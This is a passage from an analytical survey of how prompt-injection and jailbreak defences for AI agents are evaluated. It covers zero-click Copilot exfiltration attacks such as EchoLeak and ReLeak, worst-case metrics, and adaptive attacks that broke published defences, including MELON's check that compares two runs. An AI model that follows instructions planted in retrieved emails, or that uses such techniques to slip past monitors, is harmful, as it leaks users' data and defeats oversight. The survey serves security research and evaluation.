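- **Reach.** Some attacks achieve one goal against one model, while a universal attack works across many goals with little change. The Gray Swan competition produced both extremes: the simulation template, which worked in about half the scenarios, and 95 attacks that succeeded against the open model Qwen but worked on none of the closed ones.

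### EchoLeak and its successors

EchoLeak, another attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, has an unusually full public record. Copilot answers an employee's questions by retrieving relevant material from their mailbox, stored files and chats. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives the account of the finders, who worked at Aim Labs, the research arm of a security company. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, they told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft finished fixing it in May, and they published in June.

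An outsider sends an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asks Copilot an ordinary question, Copilot retrieves the email along with the company's own material and follows the instructions. The employee's browser then loads an image in the answer, which sends private information out of the company. Reddy and Gujral emphasise in *EchoLeak* that this took a single email from someone with no login. The attack got past a filter for planted instructions, a rule that removes outside links, and a browser restriction on where images may come from.

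EchoLeak thus refuted the claim that these safeguards together kept outsiders from reading a company's data through Copilot. It meets several of the six requirements well. The attack worked if the attacker sent an email and the victim used Copilot normally. The attacker could obtain anything in Copilot's context at that moment, including the chat history and any retrieved files. Ravia describes the result as a complete compromise of Copilot's "data integrity", which is the wrong term, because integrity in computer security means that attackers can't alter data, and EchoLeak's finders demonstrated that they could read it. Microsoft's decision to fix the flaw is good confirmation that it was real.

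The record lacks other details too. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711*, the public vulnerability database entry for EchoLeak, has a dash in place of the affected version. Microsoft has repaired the product, so customers can't rerun the attack to see how it behaved. Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved the email when asked about various topics, but doesn't give the number of questions tried or the share that led to a leak, so readers can't calculate how often the attack worked. Ravia also doesn't report what the research cost.

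There is also little evidence about whether criminals used the flaw. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited it in the wild. The statement rests on another search that found nothing, so its value depends on how likely Microsoft's records were to reveal a theft. Ravia repeats the statement without describing how Microsoft checked.

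Ravia says the same design flaws exist in other assistants and agents, but demonstrates them only in Copilot. Other exploits support that claim better. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. He expects the same weakness wherever a system combines private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out. The four attacks on agents that Constantin counted in July 2026 shared one underlying flaw, according to the article's headline.

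Ravia's most questionable conclusion is that protecting such systems requires new types of safeguard, one of which Aim Labs had developed. In Herley's terms, this is a claim of necessity. EchoLeak proved that Microsoft's safeguards were not sufficient, but could not have proved that customers needed Aim's. Aim's safeguard may well be useful, but showing that would require a test in which it stopped attacks.

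In June 2025 nobody outside Microsoft could tell whether the repair had removed the cause or only blocked this attack. Later exploits suggest that the cause remained. Varonis published SearchLeak in June 2026. In August, TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reported CoSnitch, a chain of flaws exploited through malicious links and false entries planted in the assistant's memory. On 3 December, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) announced three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot, developed by the EchoLeak team, which now belongs to the security company Cato Networks.

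All three ReLeak attacks begin as EchoLeak did, with an unopened email that sits in the inbox until the user makes a legitimate request and Copilot retrieves it (AIAIAI.FYI, *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot*, 2026). One of them also sends the data out through an image address, as EchoLeak did. Microsoft fixed the three routes on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November, and Cato knows of no real attacks that used them. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the researchers as saying that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak.

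The attacks support the researchers' main point, although the researchers have an interest in making it. Either Copilot could still act on instructions in a stranger's email after the May 2025 repair, or a later change made this possible again. Microsoft has been repeating Böhme's loop, but as far as is publicly known, it has repaired individual attack routes without finding a method that catches the whole class of attacks.

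### Do researchers pick unrepresentative attacks?

Researchers choose which exploits to publish, and they have reasons to prefer dramatic ones. Security companies sell protection against the attacks they discover, contests pay for successes, and few people want to read about attacks that failed. Published exploits are therefore poor evidence of how often attacks work, and a reader who judged AI agents by the headlines would probably overestimate the rate. But a single successful exploit still proves that the attack is possible, even if a thousand other attempts failed.

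Another complaint is that demonstrations give the attacker unrealistic access, which readers have to check case by case. Participants in the Gray Swan competition had details that a real attacker would first have to discover, such as the names of an agent's tools. A success that depends on such details refutes a claim of security against well-informed attackers, but it doesn't show whether an attacker without them could succeed. The complaint applies much less to EchoLeak, whose attacker needed no access beyond email. Its finders did need a detailed understanding of several Microsoft services, but an attacker would have to acquire that understanding only once and could then use it against many companies.

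The usual reply to the objection that a worked exploit is hand-picked is that attackers pick their best attempts too. A criminal who tries a thousand emails on a test account will send victims the one that worked, so the best attack predicts what victims will face better than the average attack does. This argument is persuasive when attackers can practise easily and reuse what they learn, but weaker when they get only a few tries against a system they can't examine, because they have little to select from.

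Criminals also look for the easiest way to the money, rather than for new and serious flaws as researchers do. Herley discusses a textbook principle that defenders must expect an intruder to use any available means, and notes that few people would deny that much of what can happen never does. Attackers may leave a flaw alone because they haven't discovered it or because they have an easier route to the same data. For example, a thief who can open a mailbox with a stolen password doesn't need to trick the assistant that reads it.

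A published exploit shows what an attacker could do, but it doesn't support any estimate of how many attackers will do it. Publication can raise that number, because attackers no longer have to discover the method. Microsoft had fixed both EchoLeak and ReLeak before the details were published. When a vendor hasn't fixed the flaw by then, the lack of attacks so far is weak evidence about whether anyone will use the exploit in the next month.

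## Average case and worst case

Suppose a tester tries each of five attack emails once on each of four goals, such as getting an email agent to send out a private file. Three of the twenty attempts succeed.

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Attack 4 | Attack 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal 1 | success | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Goal 2 | fail | success | success | fail | fail |
| Goal 3 | fail | fail | fail | fail | fail |
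| Goal 4 | fail | fail | fail | fail | fail |

Let S(g, a) = 1 if attack a reached goal g and 0 if it didn't. The tester could correctly report any of four results:

- average over all attempts: mean over g and a of S(g, a) = 3/20 = 15%
- best single attack: max over a of [mean over g of S(g, a)] = 1/4 = 25%
- goals reached by any attack: mean over g of [max over a of S(g, a)] = 2/4 = 50%
- existence: max over g and a of S(g, a) = 1, so at least one exploit exists

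Each result applies to a different kind of attacker. An attacker who picks a goal and an email at random has a 15% chance of success. Someone who must use the same email for every goal can achieve 25% of the goals, and someone who knows which email suits which goal can achieve 50%. An attacker who would accept any of the four harms can choose goal 1 or 2 and will succeed if the attack works again.

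In any such table, each figure in the list is at least as large as the one above it. Extra testing also affects the figures differently. Five more emails that never worked would halve the average to 7.5% and leave the other three figures unchanged. One more email that reached goal 3 would raise the share of goals reached to 75%. Adding weak attacks can therefore lower an average but not a maximum. The 50% is the worst case for these five emails, and a more determined attacker might reach more goals.

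### Measures between the average and the maximum

The table records each attack as either working or failing, but a language model can respond differently to the same prompt each time. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation*, point out that a jailbreak prompt produces a distribution of possible responses, so a tester who samples once sees only one of them. They found that prompts whose sampled outputs looked safe could also have risky continuations. A more informative measure is the risk r(x) of each input x, the probability that the system fails when it receives x.

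This risk can vary enormously between inputs that look alike. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports an experiment in which the model Grok-3 reworded 309 harmful requests in 25 ordinary ways, with no attempt at an attack. Rewording alone could change the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude.

Suppose the tester has 100 versions of one malicious email. Ninety never work, nine work 10% of the time, and one works 90% of the time. If X is a version drawn at random, these are some ways to summarise the risk:

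| Measure | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | expected value of r(X) | 1.8% |
| 99th percentile | smallest u for which r(X) ≤ u with probability at least 99% | 10% |
| Share above a threshold of 50% | probability that r(X) > 50% | 1% |
| Mean of the worst 5% | average of r(x) over the five riskiest versions | 26% |
| Maximum | largest r(x) | 90% |

The 99th percentile does not reflect the version that works 90% of the time, because that version is the 1% beyond it. The share above the threshold counts that version but would be the same if it worked 51% of the time. The mean of the worst 5% depends on how bad the worst cases are. Investors use the same measure, called conditional value at risk, for rare large losses. All five values describe only these 100 emails, and estimating the tail for other emails requires further assumptions.

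Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, proposed a sliding scale instead of a single intermediate measure. They worked with image classifiers and measured the size of the classifier's error, but the formula works for risk too:

M(q) = (expected value of r(X)^q)^(1/q)

At q = 1, M(q) is the mean, 1.8%. Raising q gives the riskiest inputs more weight, so M(2) is about 9.5% and M(10) is about 57%. As q grows, M(q) approaches the maximum of 90%. Rice and colleagues argue that people probably want a measure between the mean and the maximum. The mean can overlook a small region of high risk, and the maximum can depend on an input so improbable that nobody will ever encounter it.

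Whether that argument is good depends on where the inputs come from. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers to withstand most small alterations to an image rather than all of them, and tested them on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. An alteration could change each pixel by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255. For 88.55% of the images, their classifier gave the right answer on at least 99% of random alterations. When an attack program searched for a harmful alteration, the same classifier was right on 0.71% of images.

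They compared it with a classifier that had undergone adversarial training, meaning that its developers trained it on the most harmful alterations they could find. This second classifier was less accurate than the first on random alterations, at 82.32%, but much more accurate under attack, at 47.07%.

Robey and colleagues consider protection against every alteration overly conservative because a few rare cases cause most of the resulting loss in ordinary accuracy. That makes sense for alterations that arise by chance, such as dust on a lens or noise in a camera. But an attacker chooses alterations deliberately, and if a model withstands 99% of them, the attacker needs only one from the remaining 1%.

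### Robust accuracy

The usual measure for image classifiers under attack, robust accuracy, combines a worst case with an average. For a classifier h and n test images x₁ to xₙ with correct labels y₁ to yₙ, it is

robust accuracy = mean over i of [min over allowed alterations δ of C(xᵢ + δ, yᵢ)]

where C is 1 if h gives the correct label and 0 if it doesn't. An image counts only if the classifier is right under every allowed alteration, so the measure takes the worst result for each image and then averages over images. In the table of emails, the equivalent figure is the 50% of goals that no attack reached.

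Nobody can try every alteration, so researchers report the worst result that their attacks found. If the attacks are weak, the reported accuracy is too high. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined four attacks into a program called AutoAttack, which needs no tuning for each new classifier, and counted an image as robust only if all four failed. They ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases the robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 classifiers it was more than 10% lower. Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and did not claim that it always finds the worst case.

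RobustBench, a public leaderboard, adopted AutoAttack as its standard test. The leaderboard gave the field a shared threat model and measure, which red teaming of language models still lacks. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as widely considered the most reliable benchmark of its kind.

The problem remains unsolved. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed the 98 classifiers that RobustBench lists for CIFAR-10 with the 8-step limit, all published between 2018 and 2024. Their mean robust accuracy was 53.44%, and the best reached 75.28%. That best classifier was right on 93.6% of unaltered images, so it got about 6% of images wrong with no attacker present and another 18% wrong only under attack. Robust classifiers are also less accurate than ordinary ones on unaltered images, a loss that robust accuracy doesn't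 measure separately. The best ordinary classifiers are right on 99.5% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, and the 98 robust ones averaged 12 points less. Part of that gap comes from differences in design. Compared with ordinary classifiers of the same or a similar design, the robust ones averaged 7.6 points less.

### How privacy research changed its measure

Researchers who study privacy attacks have had an argument about averages similar to the one about red teaming. In a membership inference attack, an attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. If the model was trained on the records of patients with some disease, learning that a person's record was included reveals their diagnosis. Researchers used to score these attacks by accuracy, the share of correct guesses on a mix of records from inside and outside the training data. Random guessing scores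 50%.

In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) objected to judging attacks by their average accuracy, using two hypothetical attacks as an example. The first is always right about a known 0.1% of people and guesses at random about everyone else. The second has a 50.05% chance of being right about anybody. Both have an average accuracy of 50.05%, since 0.001 × 100% + 0.999 × 50% = 50.05%. But the first seriously breaches the privacy of a few people, while the second is practically useless.

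Real attacks had the same problem. Carlini and colleagues tested a simple attack based on the assumption that a model makes smaller errors on records it was trained on. The attack was right 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time on the 1% of images with the smallest errors, which it rated most likely to be from the training data. It was useful almost entirely for identifying images that had *not* been in the training data.

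Carlini and colleagues proposed reporting the true-positive rate, the share of training records that the attack correctly identifies, at a very low false-positive rate, the share of other records that it mistakes for training records. When they allowed a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the simple attack had a true-positive rate of 0%. Their own attack, LiRA, compares the model's behaviour on a record with the behaviour of many models trained with and without that record. At low false-positive rates, it succeeded ten times as often as earlier attacks, and *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) still calls it the state of the art.

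According to *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025), researchers now usually assess attacks with the new measure, which the paper calls a worst-case metric. But the measure is a share of all the training records, so it can stay low even when one person's record is completely exposed. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, invented an absurd "name and shame" defence to show this. The defence publishes whether one chosen person was in the training data and reveals nothing about anyone else. On a set of 50,000 records, this raises an attacker's true-positive rate above the false-positive rate by at most 1/50,000, or 0.002 percentage points. The defence therefore looks nearly perfect, and looks even better as records are added, although the chosen person has no privacy.

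Aerni and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in ordinary training. Using 20,000 models trained on random halves of CIFAR-10, they calculated LiRA's success separately for each image. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the true-positive rate was 4% across all images and 99.9% for the most exposed image. The most exposed images tended to be mislabelled or odd, such as a boat on land.

Training 20,000 models takes too much computation for routine testing. Aerni and colleagues got close to the 99.9% with 64 models by planting 500 deliberately mislabelled images and measuring the attack on those alone. When they retested five privacy defences with planted records and attacks tailored to each defence, they found about ten times as much leakage as the usual evaluation did, and the defences ranked differently. The attacks were also stronger, so the change of measure doesn't account for all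 of the increase.

An attack success rate can fall while the worst case stays the same. If someone testing an email agent adds a hundred goals that no attacker could reach, the share of goals reached will fall, but the attack that made the agent send out an employee's file will still work.

### What a proof adds

A maximum found by testing can always turn out to be too low, so testing can refute a security claim but cannot establish one. A mathematical proof can establish one, because it applies to every attack within a stated model, including those nobody has thought of.

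For image classifiers, such a proof is usually called a certificate. It guarantees that no alteration below a certain size will change the classifier's answer for a given image. The guarantee holds against future attacks as well as present ones, but it does not cover larger alterations, and the certified answer may be wrong. Croce and Hein noted in 2020 that classifiers with provable guarantees were not yet competitive with adversarially trained ones on CIFAR-10 when the allowed alterations were large.

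Differential privacy gives a comparable guarantee for training data. Developers limit the influence of each record on each training step and add random noise. In its simplest form, the guarantee means that for every possible dataset, record and attack,

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate

where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. With ε = 1 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an attacker can correctly identify a training record at most 0.27% of the time. With ε = 8, a value that researchers often treat as moderate, the same calculation gives a limit of 298%, which is no limit at all. A proof can thus be perfectly valid and still offer a customer almost nothing.

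A method can also protect data without a useful proof. Aerni and colleagues tuned a differentially private method for high accuracy, which required so little noise that the formal guarantee became meaningless. In their tests, it still protected the most exposed records better than all five defences they had retested. But the evidence for that protection is a measured attack success rate, so a stronger attack could overturn it.

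Designers can also prove limits on what an agent can be made to do, if they move the decision to act out of the language model. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a design in which ordinary software labels every input with a level of trust based on its source. Anything derived from several inputs takes the lowest of their levels, and the software carries out an action only if the inputs that control it are trusted enough. A stranger's email could not authorise the agent to send a file, whatever it contained. Shkolnikov checked all 8,729 combinations of inputs up to a certain depth, found no exception, and proved that the result extends to any depth.

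The guarantee covers the agent's actions but not the text it writes. In a fixed test of attempts to make the model follow planted instructions in its answer, the design resisted 94%, compared with 27% for the same model without it. When attackers adapted to the defence, it resisted 87%, though that test had only thirty scenarios. In one failure, a user asked for a summary of the relationship between two characters and got a haiku instead. Other failures could do more harm. For example, a planted instruction could change the account number in a summary of an invoice, and an employee could then pay the wrong account, without the agent taking any unauthorised action.

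The proof also assumes that the software that assigns the labels, checks them and carries out the actions works properly. If a faulty mail connector labelled a stranger's email as an instruction from the company, the system could send the file out without contradicting the theorem. A buyer of such a system should therefore ask for tests of these components.

### Why language models make the worst case hard to define

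Measuring the worst case requires defining which attacks are allowed and what counts as success. Image researchers had both definitions, at least for a simplified problem. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers lack both for language models.

The limit on pixel changes was meant to keep the original object recognisable. If an attacker replaces a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, a classifier that labels it "dog" hasn't failed. Jailbreaks have no such natural limit, because a model should refuse to give instructions for a bomb however the user asks. The attacker can use role play, long conversations or strings of gibberish. Some threat models even let the attacker retrain the model, which would make no sense for an image classifier because the attacker could train it to be wrong. Some successful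 jailbreaks are also trivial. If a user pastes in harmful text and asks the model to repeat it, the model produces harmful text but the user gains nothing. Rando and colleagues see no clear standard for excluding such cases.

Success is just as hard to specify, because "harmful" has no formal definition. This matters more for a maximum than for an average. One wrong verdict among a thousand attempts barely changes the average, but it can raise the maximum from 0 to 1.

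Rando and colleagues acknowledge that prompt injection is a partial exception, since software can often check whether the attacker succeeded, but the range of possible attacks is still unlimited. Shkolnikov's design avoids this problem because its guarantee depends on a text's source, not its content, so nobody has to list the texts an attacker might write.

Rando and colleagues also argue that it is difficult to define and test a rule that a language model must never produce certain outputs, because an attacker can break a harmful request into harmless-looking questions. They are responding to the view that preventing jailbreaks should be easier than protecting image classifiers, since a language model only has to avoid certain outputs, while a classifier has to keep recognising guacamole without ever mistaking a cat for it.

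They accept that newer models are generally harder to attack, but say this is progress on the average case and that the worst case has barely improved. The 2026 Gray Swan competition is consistent with that. The attack success rate against its most resistant model was about a seventeenth of the rate against its weakest, yet participants broke all thirteen models. The competition can't show how much the worst case has improved, though, because finding at least one success against every model doesn't measure how much harder successes have become to find.

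One proposal is to separate two kinds of research. To expose a danger in a real product, researchers can demonstrate an attack even if nobody can measure the harm precisely, as long as the harm is clear. To find out whether defences are improving, they should work on smaller, exactly defined problems, as image researchers did by limiting pixel changes. For language models, they could, for example, limit the attacker to an opening text of fixed length. This would make results comparable, but a real attacker could write a longer one.

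## Attackers who adapt to the defence

A company might try to lower its email agent's attack success rate by installing a filter that discards any message containing wording from known attacks. If a tester then resends those attacks, the measured rate will be 0%, even if an attacker could get past the filter by rewording one sentence.

This tester used a static attack set, a list of attacks that existed before anyone built or chose the system under test. An adaptive attacker studies the defence and changes the attack in response, which can produce very different results. In one of CAISI's tests of AI agents, new attacks raised the success rate from 11% to 81%.

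### Why a measured rate is only a lower bound

Let r(m) be the success rate of attack method m against the defended agent, and let M be the set of all methods that the threat model allows. The company wants to know how well the best of them works. The tester can try only a smaller set, T, and report the highest rate found:

max over m in T of r(m) ≤ max over m in M of r(m)

The measured rate on the left is therefore a lower bound on the best attacker's success rate. If every method in T is weak, the left side will be low for any defence, even a useless one, so a low rate alone doesn't show that the defence is strong. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) reports the same problem with models that rank search results and rate answers, which can look more robust than they are when the attacker has a small budget.

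The inequality holds for true rates, but in a real test a judge's false positives or luck can push the measured rate above the true one. The tester also has to stay within the threat model M, because an attack that M rules out doesn't refute a claim of robustness under M. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call robustness a "negative goal", because designers can at best try hard to break their own defence and fail. People who have put a lot of work into a defence are easily convinced that they tried hard enough to break it.

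### Kerckhoffs's principle

A tester looking for strong attacks has to decide how much to assume the attacker knows. Cryptographers have followed the same standard since the nineteenth century, when the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The American mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system". Security shouldn't depend on keeping the design secret, because replacing a design is slow and expensive, while users can replace a stolen key quickly.

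By this principle, the company should test its email filter against someone who knows which filter it uses and how the filter decides. Real attackers can learn this about many AI defences, because researchers publish the design and often the code. Testers differ in what they tell the attacker. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) cites Kerckhoffs and assumes that the attacker knows the agent's tools and prompt templates. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) also describes the defence's decision rules to the attacker, but withholds its internal parameters.

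Kerckhoffs's principle is about what the attacker knows. Some researchers also assume that the attacker has practically unlimited computing power, which is a separate and more controversial assumption.

### Defences for image classifiers, 2018 and 2020

A defence for an image classifier can stop standard attacks but fail against attacks designed to get around it. Standard attacks use the gradient, a calculation that shows how to change each pixel to increase the classifier's error. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that some defences only spoiled this calculation. The harmful alterations still existed, but standard attacks could no longer find them. Using attacks designed to get around this problem, they defeated seven of the nine defences they examined from a single year of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference.

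Most designers then began to test their own defences adaptively. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues report that the share of new defences with an adaptive test rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They picked thirteen recent defences from major conferences and broke every one. Most added no robustness, because under attack the defended classifier was no more accurate than an ordinary one.

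Nearly all thirteen defences had passed adaptive tests run by their own designers. A common mistake was to reuse, unchanged, an attack that had broken an earlier defence. Other designers had their attack program maximise a score that didn't correspond to success, so even a perfect search would have failed. The attacks that worked were simpler than the ones the designers had tried. Some defences combined many components but depended on only one or two, so attacking those was enough.

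Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences for their variety, before knowing the results, and all but one of the teams that designed them agreed that the attacks worked (the other didn't reply). This is strong evidence that the phrase "tested against adaptive attacks" guarantees very little. Tramèr and colleagues also concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have broken every defence. Later work on language models has partly overturned that conclusion.

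### Twelve defences for language models

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers forgot these lessons when they turned to language models. Designers of defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection mostly tested them with fixed lists of old attacks, or with general-purpose attack programs that they hadn't adjusted to the defence. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The paper appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

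*The Attacker Moves Second* describes adaptive attacks as a loop of four steps: propose, score, select and update. An attacker facing the email agent might propose ten emails and score each by how close the agent came to sending out the file. The attacker would then select the best two, use what they revealed about the defence to update the approach, and propose ten more. Scores that give partial credit help, because an email that the filter almost let through is a better starting point than one it blocked with high confidence.

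Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attacker. The first used gradients, as in image research. This method is still unreliable for text, and the team tried it on only one defence. The second was a language model that learned from rewards to write better attacks, with five tries per session and 32 sessions for each test case. The third was a search program in which a language model kept rewriting the most promising attacks. The fourth was a group of more than 500 people, who competed for $20,000 in prizes across 40 challenges and could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it responded.

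The automated attackers got these results:

| How the defence works | Adaptive attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Extra wording in the prompt | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, over 95% each; RPO, 98% |
| Training on examples of attacks | StruQ and Circuit Breakers, 100% each; MetaSecAlign, 96% |
| A separate detector that screens text | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor, over 90% each; PIGuard, 71% |
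| A hidden check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about | MELON, 95%; Data Sentinel, bypassed in every case |

The change is clearest for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. Spotlighting uses special markers to help the model tell trusted text from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model working on it. On AgentDojo, a public test suite with simulated email, banking, travel and messaging accounts, the static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences. The search program succeeded over 95% of the time against both. One attack got past Prompt Sandwiching, despite the repeated request, by presenting the malicious task as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted.

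The attacks on MELON directly test Kerckhoffs's principle. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and if the agent takes the same actions again, MELON concludes that planted text caused them. The search program reached a 76% attack success rate without knowing about this check. It reached 95% when given the full design, by finding attacks that made the agent act differently in the two runs. Keeping the design secret gave some protection, but the defence still failed in most cases.

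The human attackers beat every challenge. Nasr and colleagues compared them with the search program on a selection of scenarios, and the program succeeded in 69% while the people, taken together, succeeded in 100%. The program's success rate was therefore only a lower bound on what attackers could achieve. In the other 31% of scenarios, a tester who relied on the program would have credited the defence with stopping an attack that people could carry out. The comparison doesn't show that a typical person is a better attacker than the program, because the human result combines the successes of several hundred people.

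Part of the rise from 1% to 95% comes from extra tries. The search could try many texts on each goal and learn from the failures, while the static test was limited to the texts on its list. The 95% is therefore not the chance that the first malicious email works. The successes do look real, because the team checked all of them by hand to make sure that the attacks hadn't merely fooled the automatic scoring.

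### Weaker attackers and the tests of 2026

Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers a lot of computing power, and people often helped develop the attacks. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) wanted a test that anyone could repeat cheaply. Their attacker is a language model that gets six rounds to improve each attack. It isn't told which defence the agent uses, and its only feedback is how often an attack succeeded. That much feedback is realistic, since a thief who redirects payments can count the ones that arrive.

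Even this attacker raised the attack success rate against several defences. PIGuard blocked every static attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of the adaptive ones succeeded. For another filter, DataFilter, the rate rose from 12.6% to 33.4%. The increases depended heavily on the model being protected. When PIGuard protected Gemini 2.5 Flash, only 4.6% of adaptive attacks succeeded.

Ma and colleagues also found that the success rate depended on the user's request. On GPT-4o-mini, 17.3% of adaptive attacks got past PIGuard when the user had spelled out exactly what the agent should do. The figure rose to 54.2% when the user had told the agent to do whatever some outside text required, such as the tasks on an online to-do list. A filter that looks for instructions is poorly suited to the second case, because the user has asked the agent to follow instructions from that source.

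Zhang and colleagues tested a defence called SnapGuard against pop-ups that looked like ordinary sign-in or security notices but had a button leading somewhere harmful. SnapGuard reduced the attack success rate against a browser agent from 89.3% to 15.9%, but nearly all of its alarms came from a check on the page's visual complexity, which plain borders in the test screenshots happened to trigger. When the attacker could vary the page's appearance, with at most ten tries per page, the success rate rose to 80.6%. The researchers then ran each chosen page three more times, so this figure doesn't depend on one lucky response during the attacker's tries.

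Their headline average, a success rate of about 92% across all defences, is weaker evidence about adaptation than it seems. Most of the defences they tested had barely reduced the success rate of the fixed attacks, so adapting the attacks could raise it only a little.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares seven defences on a small open model. The highest success rate against each defence averaged 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against defences with low static rates, including PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign. However, the static rates come from 420 test cases. To save computing time, the researchers ran the adaptive attacks on only 40 cases, which they had selected as vulnerable, and this selection may explain some of the gap.

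He and colleagues also present their own defence, which kept the success rates of all six of their adaptive attacks below 10%. That is encouraging, but nearly all of the thirteen image defences had the same kind of evidence in 2020. The result will be more convincing if attackers with no stake in the defence get similar results.

### Nine configurations under sustained attack

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) tested defences against a persistent, adaptive attacker. They put three secrets, such as an access code, in a chatbot's standing instructions and had an automated attacker try to extract them through the chat. The attacker made ten attacks per round and used the results to plan the next round. They ran more than 20,000 attacks across nine configurations, including one with no defence.

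Defences that did well at first often failed later. One defence placed security rules at both the start and the end of the instructions. It leaked only harmless fragments in the first 25 rounds, in 0.4% of cases, but leaked all three secrets in round 277. The other standalone defences without an output filter failed sooner, the earliest in round 39. The attacker usually got almost nothing for a long time and then succeeded in a single round, so the early results gave little warning.

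Only the two configurations with output filtering leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. The filter was ordinary program code that checked each reply before the user saw it and blocked any containing text from the standing instructions. An attacker's wording cannot change the rule that such code applies.

But the perfect score is partly a result of how the test was designed. The scoring program looked for leaks by matching text, much as the filter did, so a reply that revealed a secret in coded form would have passed the filter and counted as safe. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this gap. Their claim that everything else broke also needs qualifying. When they combined all the defences except the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but the worst leak scored 0.10 on a scale where a single secret scored 0.30, so the scoring program detected no complete secret. The researchers work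 for a company that sells AI testing tools, and they recommend those tools in the paper, so an independent repeat with a scorer that recognises coded leaks would be valuable.

### Defences outside the model

Some defences take the decision away from the language model. Examples include output filters and Shkolnikov's design, in which ordinary software uses the source of each input to decide what an agent may do. An attacker who fools the model still has to get the harmful action past the software. Such defences have produced excellent results on static tests, but so had the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke.

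Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, made this point and then tested Progent, which checks every action against a list of permissions. Progent reduced the success rate of attacks from 25.8% on an undefended agent to 4.2%. The researchers then wrote an adaptive attack aimed at Progent's most obvious weakness, a language model that writes and updates the permissions. This attack, which presented the malicious action as a routine step that somebody had already approved, succeeded only 2.6% of the time.

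An adaptive attack that does worse than the standard one is probably a poor attack. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that its gentler wording, meant to seem harmless to the model that writes the permissions, also made the agent less likely to follow the injected instructions. They used one hand-written attack template and a small model that ignored many injections even without a defence, and they say the result doesn't establish that Progent is robust. Progent's designers had earlier reported success rates between about 0.5% and 4.2% for their adaptive attacks.

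*AutoDojo* provides better evidence because its attacker revises its attacks. On GPT-4o-mini, the attack success rate was 7.7% against Progent and 28.0% against PIGuard. CaMeL, which tracks where each piece of data came from and limits what the agent can do with it, was the most effective defence overall. ROPE, another defence of this type, also did well, though several of the researchers behind it also worked on the benchmark.

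Six rounds of rewriting is a mild test, though, and nobody in these studies tried hard to cause harm using only actions that the software permits. The protection also made agents less useful. In the test by Narisetty and colleagues, the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed while under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1% with Progent. In *AutoDojo*, CaMeL reduced ordinary usefulness more than any other defence on four of the five models.

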